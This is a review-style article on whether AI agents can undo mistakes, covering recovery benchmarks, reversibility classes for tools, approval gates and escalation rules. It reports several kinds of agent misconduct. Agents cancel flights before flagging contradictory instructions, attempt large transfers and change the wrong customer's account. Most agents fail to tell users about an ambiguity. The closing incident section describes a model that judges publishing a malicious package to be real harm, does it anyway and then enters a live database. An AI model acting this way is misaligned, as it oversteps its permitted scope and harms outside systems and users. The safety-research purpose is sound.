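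*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* argues that models do worse in multi-turn conversations mainly because they misread what users mean, not because they lack ability. It reports that a method aimed at this mismatch substantially reduces the drop in performance. This supports the view that misinterpretation causes much of the drop, although better instructions could also help by preventing the bad drafts that lead to self-conditioning.

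### Staying with a failing investment

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini does the same. In a classic business exercise, the model gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between them.

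After bad results, the model gave the originally chosen division an average of $4.65 million when o4-mini had made the choice itself and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. People in the original experiment showed the opposite tendency, investing most when their own choice had failed. In 500 trials as an adviser, o4-mini never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division.

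The results changed when two instances of the model decided together. Barkett and colleagues recorded escalation in 99.2% of trials when the two were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge. Systems in which several agents deliberate may therefore be at risk of escalation, but the evidence comes from 500 trials with one model.

In the last experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had supported a failing division for more than 20 years. The executive's share options depended on that division, and the prompt also mentioned a divorce and a child's college fees. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. This is weak evidence of escalation, because the model had made no earlier investment of its own and the prompt gave the executive personal reasons to favour the division.

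### Matching the remedy to the cause

An agent that fails because of short sight needs lookahead, or training that gives early steps credit for their later effects. Neither reliably fixes faulty execution. To simulate ten moves, a model has to track the position through all ten, and a model with faulty execution does this badly. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, Tree of Thoughts had the model propose several continuations, score them and keep the best. It used 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and lowered success for three of the four models, although the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

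For faulty execution, *The Deterministic Horizon* recommends passing long, exact computations to a dedicated program. The agent can also read the current state before acting instead of relying on memory, and software can reject illegal actions before they take effect. If old errors are part of the problem, removing them from the text may help. Lookahead in an exact simulator would catch illegal moves, but checking each move just before carrying it out would catch them too. The simulator must also start from the right position, which GPT-5 mini often failed to supply in the corridor test.

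An agent with a fixed belief needs to compare what the rival explanations predict, ideally before it runs a test. The gene-network experiments suggest that this could help a lot, but their predictions came from the simulation's true rules. A real investigator doesn't have those rules and would need a good model of the system or an expert. When the belief comes from an early guess about what a user wants, restarting from complete instructions may be enough.

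Looking further ahead doesn't correct a false belief, because the agent uses the same belief to judge every future it simulates. In the earlier example of an irreversible action that gains or loses 100, the true probability of a gain was 0.6, and waiting to learn the outcome was the better choice even though waiting lost 5. An agent that wrongly puts the probability at 0.99 values acting at 98 and waiting at 94, so it acts without waiting, even though it plans correctly and takes future learning into account.

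## Whether computer-using agents can go back after an error

When a computer-using agent, which reads screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, notices a mistake, it still has to deal with the changes it has made to a file, whereas a model that only reasons in text can drop a bad idea and write a new one. For example, if the agent deletes the wrong text box while preparing a slideshow, it can work around the loss, reopen the original file and start again, or restore the slide to how it was before the deletion.

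*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method that let web agents go back. The agent tried several actions on a page, a model scored the resulting pages, and the agent continued from the most promising one. The agent carried out each action on the actual site rather than simulating it. To return to an earlier page, the software reset the site and replayed the actions that had led there, as *WebOperator* (2025) explains. On VisualWebArena, a set of imitation shopping, forum and classified-ad sites, this search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

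The reset was possible because the researchers ran the sites themselves. On a real shop, an agent that tried "place order" as one of five options would have bought something. *WebOperator* replays the route in a second browser tab. If the page there doesn't match the saved one, it stops and leaves the first tab untouched. But both tabs are connected to the same shop, so replaying an order would place it twice.

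Many desktop programs allow neither method, so Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested in *Lost in Recovery* whether agents can go back after an error on their own, using ordinary clicks and keystrokes.

### When a state counts as restored

Bang and colleagues count a state as restored if the actions that originally completed the task from there complete it again. Suppose an agent has to export a report as a PDF, and the last five clicks of a successful run export it. After the agent has gone off course and come back to the point before those clicks, the software repeats them. If the right PDF appears in the right folder, the state counts as restored.

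Comparing screenshots alone would miss some failures. While off course, the agent may have changed a hidden setting for where PDFs are saved. The screen would look the same as before, but the five clicks would now save the file in the wrong place. To count as restored, the state must also closely match the earlier screenshot, because the replay can succeed even from a screen that is visibly wrong. When only one of the two conditions held, human judges rejected the return 81.2% of the time, so either test alone would pass many states that people consider unrestored. The judges worked from screenshots and records of the agent's actions, so they could have overlooked hidden changes too.

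The replay detects only changes that affect the task. If the agent deleted a holiday photo while off course, the PDF would still come out right and the state could count as restored. Bang and colleagues mention an agent that tidies a folder and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. Their criterion would miss that damage unless the task's checker covered those files.

### Pushing a successful run off course

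The RETRACE framework builds each test from a run in which the agent succeeded at a task from OSWorld or WindowsAgentArena, two collections of desktop tasks. It first replays the same actions three times and keeps the run only if all three replays succeed. About 64% of the runs passed this filter. Without it, a slow-loading window could make it look as if the agent had failed to go back when it had succeeded.

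The software then replays the run up to a chosen step and hands control to a copy of the same model, which is told to go as far off course as it can. The copy usually takes one action in the short tests and up to five in the long ones. The agent being tested then takes over for a limited number of steps, and the software replays the rest of the original run from wherever the agent ends up.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the agent can return to the earlier state. If the saboteur closes a document without saving it, for example, that state may be impossible to recover. An agent that fails to return may therefore have had no way back, or it may not have found one or not have looked for one.

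### Going back compared with starting again

Bang and colleagues also measured how much a perfect return would help. They took 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, had failed, and used another model to find the step where each run went wrong. Software then returned the agent to a chosen point, using the same reset and replay as Koh and colleagues, and the agent made five new attempts from there. The agent did better than when it started from the beginning, whether it resumed just before the error, at a step chosen by a model, or even at a random earlier step. The advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts.

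One would expect this if the early part of a task is easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent gets through the first half of a task 60% of the time and the second half 50%. A fresh start then succeeds 30% of the time, and resuming from the middle succeeds 50%. Over five attempts, the chances of at least one success are 83% and 97%, so resuming's advantage shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. Kim and colleagues found that a fresh start beats continuing from a wrong beginning, and returning to the last good point may beat both, because the agent keeps its correct work.

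### What agents do without being told

When agents simply continued from the sabotaged state, they seldom restored the earlier state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of OSWorld tests when it had at most two steps, and in 6% when it had up to ten. The rates for GPT-5.4 were 18% and 5%, and EvoCUA-32B's rate never exceeded 2%.

Bang and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence that extra steps don't help, but it could also mean that some agents went back and then carried on with the task. After ten steps, such an agent would be well past the state it had restored, and the researchers check only its final state. An agent that repaired the damage by another route could also fail this check. The researchers also found that the agents' written reasoning did not much resemble instructions for going back, which suggests that they rarely tried, although an agent can press Ctrl+Z without writing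 much about it.

In another condition, Bang and colleagues told the agent to return and showed it a screenshot of the state to restore. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tests. The agents were therefore able to repair at least some of the planted errors. In real use, though, an agent would also have to notice the error and work out which state to return to.

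The gains were smallest for EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which developers had trained extensively on examples of completing tasks. Bang and colleagues suggest that such training weakens the ability to go back. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in size and origin, and each was tested on states from its own runs. The weakness also varied between test sets. With one form of instruction, EvoCUA-32B succeeded in 0% to 4% of the short OSWorld tests, depending on its settings, but 14% to 20% of the Windows tests.

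### Whether recovery finishes more tasks

The researchers then added recovery to complete OSWorld runs. A separate model watched for errors and chose the step to return to, and the agent tried to get there before continuing. The table gives the share of tasks completed, in per cent, with the spread over two runs:

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27 ± 0.70 | 71.81 ± 1.51 |
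| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76 ± 0.64 | 41.56 ± 4.14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25 ± 1.55 | 15.74 ± 0.65 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88 ± 4.39 | 51.55 ± 2.54 |

Bang and colleagues conclude that recovery helps when it is accurate and does harm when it is weak. The results fit that conclusion, but they are also compatible with no effect, because all four differences are smaller than the combined spread of the figures being compared, and two runs are too few to estimate that spread well. In a separate experiment with three runs, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 39.38% to 44.26% with the best of four ways of describing the target state. The average gain over the four was 2.12 points.

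Even if the gain is real, it might not come from restoring the computer. After each return to a recovery point, the software also deletes everything after that point from the agent's context, and Sinha and colleagues found that an error-free history alone helps a model.

Two cases show how an inaccurate return does harm. In one, a terminal window covered the document after the return, but the agent behaved as though the font menu were still open and scrolled down to find Times New Roman. In the other, the mouse pointer happened to be over the right-align button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

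### Counts that include more kinds of recovery

Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) report a much higher recovery rate in *BEAP-Agent*. Their agent treats a task as a tree of options. When it judges that its current path is blocked, it uses mouse and keyboard actions to return to an earlier state, records the failed path and makes a new plan. It backtracked in 35.8% of OSWorld tasks, and 65.5% of its attempts to backtrack succeeded.

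However, GPT-4o, which was part of the agent, classified each backtracking attempt as a success or failure. It checked whether the agent was back in a valid state, without replaying any later actions. Backtracking raised the share of the 369 tasks completed only from 26.3% to 28.2%, a difference of about seven tasks, although the agent backtracked in about 132.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied how agents recovered from errors in ordinary runs, without planting errors or offering help. They counted an error as recovered once it no longer hindered the agent, however the agent got past it. For example, one agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, noticed the problem and reopened the airline's site. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps.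 Even in runs where agents recovered from every error, they completed only 60.0% of the tasks.

### Newer models and their own mistakes

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced each failed run to the first mistake the agent never undid. They then put the same agent back 0 to 25 steps after that mistake, without warning it of the error. Each agent had three attempts. GPT 5.5 did best, but it completed only 25.5% of the tasks even from its most favourable starting point. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7%.

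Agents explicitly recognized the inherited mistake in at most 44.0% of cases. They completed the task in 15.6% of the runs where they noticed the mistake, only slightly more than the 12.2% where they didn't. They often described the problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. Half of the mistakes took 17 steps or more to become evident, and in 60% of the cases with a visible sign, the sign appeared only at the last step.

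These low rates are compatible with those of Duan and colleagues because Hu and colleagues selected mistakes that the agent had already failed to fix, whereas Duan and colleagues counted every slip, including the many that agents fixed almost at once. Comparing agents is difficult because each was tested on its own failures, and a stronger agent tends to fail on harder tasks.

Even a few steps' delay can reduce an agent's chance of recovering from an error. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, had agents take over at different numbers of steps after a mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. Hu and colleagues found no such steady decline for GPT 5.5, but fewer runs were eligible at the longer delays, so the mix of tasks changed.

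*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether 12 models could recover from errors when working as agents that send commands to software directly instead of using a screen. The errors came from earlier runs by open models and were easy to overlook. For example, an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line gets a message that the command succeeded. To recover, a model had to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. In customer-service tasks, it also had to follow the company's policy and tell the user what had happened. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, the newest model in these studies, recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% when it received a repair plan.

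Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues checked whether each of the 129 errors could still be corrected. They corrected 57 themselves, proved from the software's code that 15 couldn't be corrected, and couldn't settle the other 57. They then tested GPT-6.1-sol on 75 of the errors, including 37 that they had corrected. Given a repair plan, it recovered from 54% of those 37 and failed on the rest even though those errors could be corrected. Correcting an error doesn't guarantee, however, that the whole task can still be completed.

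In the experiment, the 12 models together corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 runs without help. They corrected it in 33 runs when told that an earlier action was wrong, in 33 when also told which action it was, and in 151 when given a repair plan. A general reminder to check for mistakes may therefore achieve little. In RETRACE, the target screenshot may have contributed more to the 17.86-point gain than the instruction to go back.

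The studies use such different criteria that nobody should rank agents by comparing their rates:

| Study | What counts as recovery | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | The original remaining actions complete the task, and the screen matches | 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, without instructions and with up to ten steps |
| Lu and colleagues | The agent's own tracking model judges that it is back in a valid state | 65.5% of attempts |
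| Duan and colleagues | The error no longer stands in the way | 54.8% of desktop errors, 32.8% of web errors |
| Hu and colleagues | The agent completes the task in at least one of three attempts | At most 25.5% |
| Dokme and colleagues | The agent corrects the error, protects other data, finishes the task and meets any duties to the user | 16% for the best model, without help |

A task-completion score can miss damage that matters to the user. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, and some left a duplicate payment. Conversely, Llama-3.3-70B, working from repair plans, corrected ten errors in customer-service tasks but never did what the user had asked for.

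### Training agents to recover

Hu and colleagues ran a better test of whether training on successful runs is the problem. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries from real mistakes, and another on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. Without either kind of training, the model noticed 19.9% of inherited errors. Training on successes raised this to 23.6%, and training on recoveries raised it to 35.2%. Training on successes therefore helped a little, whereas Bang and colleagues' explanation might suggest it would make the model worse at noticing errors. Their explanation could still be right about restoring a state, which is a different skill.

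The copy trained on recoveries also did better on tasks it started from scratch. Its success rate on these rose from 9.2% to 24.5%, while the other copy reached 13.8%. Complete recovery remained rare. When the recovery-trained copy took over immediately after a mistake, it completed 4.7% of the tasks, up from 1.2%. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it completed none.

In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command that restores an earlier state exactly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to decide when to use the command and to write a short note on what it learned from the abandoned path. The agent keeps the note after rewinding, so it can avoid repeating the mistake. Training rewarded the model for a note if the model made more progress after rewinding than it had on the abandoned path.

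The table shows the share of tasks completed, in per cent. In the second column of results, the agent could rewind whenever it chose, but an irreversible failure ended the run. In the third, it could also rewind after such a failure, for up to three attempts in all:

| Environment | No rewind | Rewind before failure | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 58.8 | 63.5 | 95.3 |
| Sokoban | 76.6 | 87.5 | 93.7 |
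| ALFWorld | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7 | 62.0 | 71.2 |

The command alone wasn't enough, since a version of the model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did slightly worse in all four environments when it could rewind. In Minesweeper, its success rate fell from 54.6% to 51.6%. The notes mattered most after a failure. Replacing them with the raw record of the abandoned path lowered the Minesweeper result for up to three attempts from 95.3% to 69.7%.

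### What a simulator's rewind hides

In Minesweeper, the player uncovers squares on a grid and loses if one contains a mine. A player who can rewind after hitting a mine learns where it is and loses almost no progress. Much of the rise from 63.5% to 95.3% may come from learning mine locations this way. In "Heaven or Hell", the problem in which one of two actions leads to permanently low reward, an agent with a rewind command could try both actions and keep the better one. In Sokoban, rewinding can get a box out of a corner, which no legal move can do.

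The command therefore changes the problem as well as the agent's ability to solve it. An agent trained this way could learn to try dangerous actions first and rewind afterwards, which is useful in a simulator but would be harmful on a live system. Ye and colleagues didn't test for this, but they warn that restoring a simulator does not reverse real-world consequences. They recommend safeguards for external actions and human oversight where the effects may be irreversible.

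On a real service, going back usually means taking a new action that compensates for the old one. An agent can cancel a flight it booked by mistake, but the airline may keep a fee and the original fare may no longer be available. Dokme and colleagues found this problem in their simulated shop and airline, where some corrections left price differences that the agent could not undo. A strict test such as RETRACE's might reject a cancelled booking because the screen now lists a cancellation, while a looser test would accept it and miss the fee.

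Some errors can't be corrected once the agent has made them. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 runs step by step to find when each error became impossible to correct. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and in all nine it was the mistaken action itself. Another 14 errors were still correctable when the run ended. An agent with perfect recovery skills could have repaired those 14 at any point, but it could have avoided the other nine only by stopping before it acted.

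## Safeguards that check whether an action can be undone

A safeguard against permanent mistakes has to work before the agent acts, because agents don't reliably hold back on their own. *AgentAbstain* gave 17 models tasks that contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. The models were about as likely to decline tasks that would have changed something (63.0%) as tasks that only asked for information (62.0%). Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

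*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. An agent that has cancelled a flight, for example, can no longer keep the old booking while it looks for a new one. Several research groups have therefore moved the check on whether an action can be undone into the software around the model.

### What an agent can take back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's context from the world. The context is text, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. Whether the world can go back depends on what the agent did, and they sort actions into four classes:

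| Class | What it takes to undo the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Editing a file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Sending a payment that has settled |

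The name of the first class, "idempotent", is misleading. It normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the paper formally defines it this way too. Deleting a file fits that definition, so anyone who applied it literally would put deletion in the safest class, which should contain only actions that change nothing.

Compensation offsets an effect without erasing it. The idea comes from databases, where a 1987 method called sagas pairs each step of a long transaction with a step that compensates for it. If an agent emails the wrong meeting time, a correction an hour later is usually enough, unless someone has already left for the meeting.

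Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". This follows from their definitions, since no planner can avoid a cancellation fee after the booking. The conclusion is useful because it shows developers where to intervene. They can add ways to undo an action, or arrange a task so that the permanent steps come last.

They also tested a method for users who change their minds partway through a task, for example by switching from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal. The software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for everything from there on, and plans again. A language model rated the results from 1 to 5. This method scored 3.07, compared with 3.17 for starting again and 2.78 for adding the new instructions and carrying on.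 It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again.

Most of that saving comes from the design of the test. The simulated user always interrupted right after the first compensable or irreversible action, so there was rarely more than one step to discard. If the user interrupted later, the method would also cancel a good hotel booking made after a faulty email.

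The gain in quality is also uncertain. When Zhai and colleagues broke the results down by the share of reversible tools, compensating averaged 3.13 and carrying on averaged 3.09. With Claude Haiku 4.5, compensating scored 2.07 and ignoring the user's change altogether scored 2.08. All the tools were simulated.

### Declaring what each tool can undo

Someone has to decide which class an action belongs to. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) does this for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The classes are R0 (no effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable), R3 (hard to recover) and R4 (irreversible).

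An action counts as reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A log of past edits may meet only the first condition.

Each tool's entry declares a class, gives the reason for it and links to evidence. It can also state how to compensate for the action, how long an undo remains available and whether the tool discloses information. The declared class covers the broadest effect the tool can have, and rules can lower it for narrower uses, such as previewing an edit without saving it. The classifier applies the first matching rule, without using a language model, and puts any tool it doesn't recognize in R4. By default, the software prompts a person before any action in R2 to R4 and leaves the rest to existing permissions.

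An operator can lower a file edit's class to R1 by arranging for a backup first. If the backup fails, the edit returns to its original class. The classifier only checks for confirmation that the backup exists, so other software has to make and restore the backup.

The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 rule checks. The expected answers came from the same rules the classifier uses, so the result shows that it follows its rules but not that the rules are right. The recovery experiments are more informative. In one, an agent changed a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph of it. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files, while merging the versions preserved it in all four.

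In another experiment, the documented way to undo a Git commit (a saved version of the code) restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost unsaved text from a formatted editor. Labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

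Waghmare and Sufi did not test simultaneous edits or a live deployment, so they can't say whether the classes reduce real harm.

### Why disclosure is a hard case

Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because deleting it doesn't make its readers forget it. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable. Each classification suits some emails. A second message can correct a meeting time, but it can't recover a salary list sent to the wrong person. The right class depends on the content and the recipient, which can't be determined from the tool's name.

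Disclosure can also result from steps that look harmless separately. For example, an agent can read a private file and then request a web address that contains text from the file, which sends that text to an outside server. To prevent this, Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks the session. Once the agent has read data, the software moves any action that could send data out to R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

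They applied this guard to recorded runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29 cases, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked in 18. The 11 additional cases all depend on treating web requests as possible leaks. The recordings come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody was there to approve or refuse actions.

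### Learning which changes are reversible

Before language model agents, researchers tried to get similar information from experience instead of labels. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return to the starting position. Before each action, the agent estimates how well the return policy could get back afterwards. If a successful return earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back. When it is too low, the agent skips the action and switches to the return policy.

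In a small grid, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets of the environment by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated robot arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training, and a running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many. But the return policy also has to learn, and it can miss dangerous states early on. Those mistakes are acceptable in simulation, but not when an agent could delete a company's records.

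Like Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition, the method blocks even good outcomes that cannot be undone. In a grid with two equally good goals, it kept the agent away from the one it could not leave. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes.

In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility from the order of events. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes their model as predicting whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. For example, recordings might often show a whole vase followed by a broken one, but never the opposite.

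*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this method for using a fixed time window, which misses slower ways to undo an action, and for applying one threshold to every situation. The order of events can also reflect habit rather than whether an action can be undone. If people often open accounts and rarely close them, opening an account will look permanent even if closing one takes a single click.

### Penalties for closing off options

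A designer can reduce an action's reward instead of forbidding the action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily the agent can reach other states. A state N steps away counts as γᴺ, so with γ = 0.9 a state five steps away counts as 0.59 and an unreachable one as 0. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent's action lowers these values.

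*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) applies the idea to goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the penalty as

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Here Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still achieve if it switched to goal i, a is the proposed action and a₀ is a baseline such as doing nothing. The agent scales this sum, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from its reward. The other goals can be random, and they stand in for the goal the designer should have specified. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that correcting an agent's goal is futile if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable.

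In the gridworld by Leike and colleagues, pushing the box into the corner earned 2 points more than taking the detour. The agent would take the detour if the penalty for the push exceeded the penalty for the detour by more than 2 points, and the designer would not have to specify that the box mattered. But if the penalty's weight, λ, is too small, the penalty changes nothing, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. The original method has no principled way to choose λ.

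It also requires computing the best achievable return for every other goal, which is impractical for most real tasks. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, showed that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in large simulated worlds. Overman and Bayati instead use scores from separate overseers and adjust λ after each outcome. This controls the long-run rate of failures, but it can't guarantee that the agent will be able to undo the first one.

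### Blocking or simulating an action in advance

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that checks whether a change can be undone before letting a language model agent make it. The gate searches a handwritten list for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action and scores each step from 0 to 1. It blocks the action if the lowest score in the sequence is below 0.80 or if no sequence exists.

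They tested the gate with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower than before. In the shop, five of the six models did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges there, even though customers may legitimately request them.

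Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. A reduced version of the gate that blocked almost every change gained 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080 in that experiment. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the gate works better than blocking most actions, and that task scores don't measure prevented harm.

Their gate doesn't simulate the full result of an action. WebDreamer, a web agent from 2024, uses a language model to describe what each candidate click would probably lead to. It then scores the descriptions and carries out only the most promising action. Unlike the tree search by Koh and colleagues, it doesn't try the options on the actual site.

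When a model simulates the next page, the simulation contains only what the model predicts. If the model predicts that a "Continue" button opens a summary, but the button places the order, the simulation won't reveal the mistake. Simulation can filter out many poor choices, but a permanent action needs a more dependable check, such as a confirmation step built into the site.

### When to pass a decision to a person

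An agent that can't rule out a mistake can ask someone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when it should. Let e be the probability that the agent is wrong, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of a review. Acting has an expected cost of eL and asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

eL > c, or equivalently e > c/L.

Suppose a wrong payment loses $400 and a review takes $20 worth of someone's time. The agent should ask for a review if its chance of being wrong is above 20/400, or 5%. An agent with an 8% chance of being wrong should ask, because acting would lose $32 on average, but one with a 3% chance should go ahead, since its expected loss is only $12. If the agent could recall a wrong payment for $25, the threshold would rise to 80%. The agent therefore needs to be less sure when it can undo an action at low cost. Unlike the theorems on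 asking a mentor for help, this rule assumes that the agent already knows its chance of error.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with a statistic indicating how accurate the prediction was likely to be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model handed off half of its decisions. This threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, but 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for the larger GPT-5-mini. Size therefore doesn't predict how readily a model hands off decisions. For two models the estimate was above 100%, which means they would have handed off most decisions even if their predictions were certain to be right.

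The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as a review, so they should ask when the expected accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often each model correctly chose between acting and asking, in per cent:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
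| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

In the combined result, the models still chose wrongly in about one case in five and one in eight, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju are generous to call it near-optimal. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision absent from those examples.

All these prompts included the accuracy statistic, which a real agent may not have. The trained model had learned the arithmetic but still couldn't estimate its chance of error, so without the statistic it made up a figure. At the same cost ratio, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

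### Wrong labels and wrong targets

A gate fails if a dangerous action is labeled safe, even if the gate treats unknown tools as irreversible. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of the registry. Only 75 ratings matched the registry's, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. An AI system had proposed most of Sufi's ratings and he approved them in batches, so they aren't a reliable standard either. Tools also come with hints from their developers, such as "read-only". For 20 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, relying on these hints would have let through an action that requires approval under the registry.

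Correctly labelling an action as reversible or irreversible doesn't stop an agent from taking it on the wrong target. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. When the search returned only that other customer, 13 models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the search return an account only after the user gave the matching street address. With this check, the models could not change the wrong account if the user knew the address and gave it truthfully, and they completed about as many tasks as when there was only one such customer.

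Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when agents have an undo tool. In these tasks, the search results showed one matching record but gave the total as two. Agents that had previously held back acted more often when they could reverse the action. Yet 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs, and an undo tool does little to help a user who doesn't know that anything went wrong.

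### Small steps and too many questions

Actions that are acceptable one at a time can together cause a large loss. A hundred cancellations with a $30 fee each cost $3,000, but POLAR would give them the same score as a single cancellation because it counts only the weakest step. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme allows a preset budget for compensable actions. With a limit of $100, the agent would have to ask before the fourth cancellation. Money is easy to total, but it is harder to set a limit for a hundred small edits that other people have since built on.

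Stricter checks also mean more interruptions. In the recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 runs. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, 651 would have stopped for approval at least once. People who see that many harmless requests may start approving them without reading them. This problem is known as approval fatigue, but none of these studies measured it.

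If a tired reviewer catches only a share r of the mistakes, asking is worthwhile under the escalation rule when erL > c. In the $400 example, a reviewer who catches one mistake in four raises the threshold for asking from 5% to 20%, assuming the review takes as long as a careful one.

Limiting the gate's requests to the most severe actions would have reduced them from 1,904 to 1,087, but the gate would have caught only 9 of the 29 attacks instead of all of them. Backing up files first would have removed just one request from the ordinary runs, because only one action in those runs was a file change that a private copy could fully undo.

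## What incident reports show about irreversible actions

Agents have already taken irreversible actions on live systems, and some of the companies and people affected have published detailed accounts. The most thorough accounts concern Anthropic's Claude models, which broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three such incidents. Anthropic's alignment assessment in September 2026 added a fourth and withdrew part of the July report's explanation.

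### Models that took the internet for a simulation

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't list which systems were in scope.

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions and treated it as part of the simulation. By about action 70, it had decided to publish a harmful package in a public software registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. At action 81, it noted signs that the registry was real. At the next action, it wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and not okay, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It worked on the plan for about 1,300 more actions before publishing the package.

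Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. The registry removed the package within an hour, which prevented further installations but could not reverse the earlier ones.

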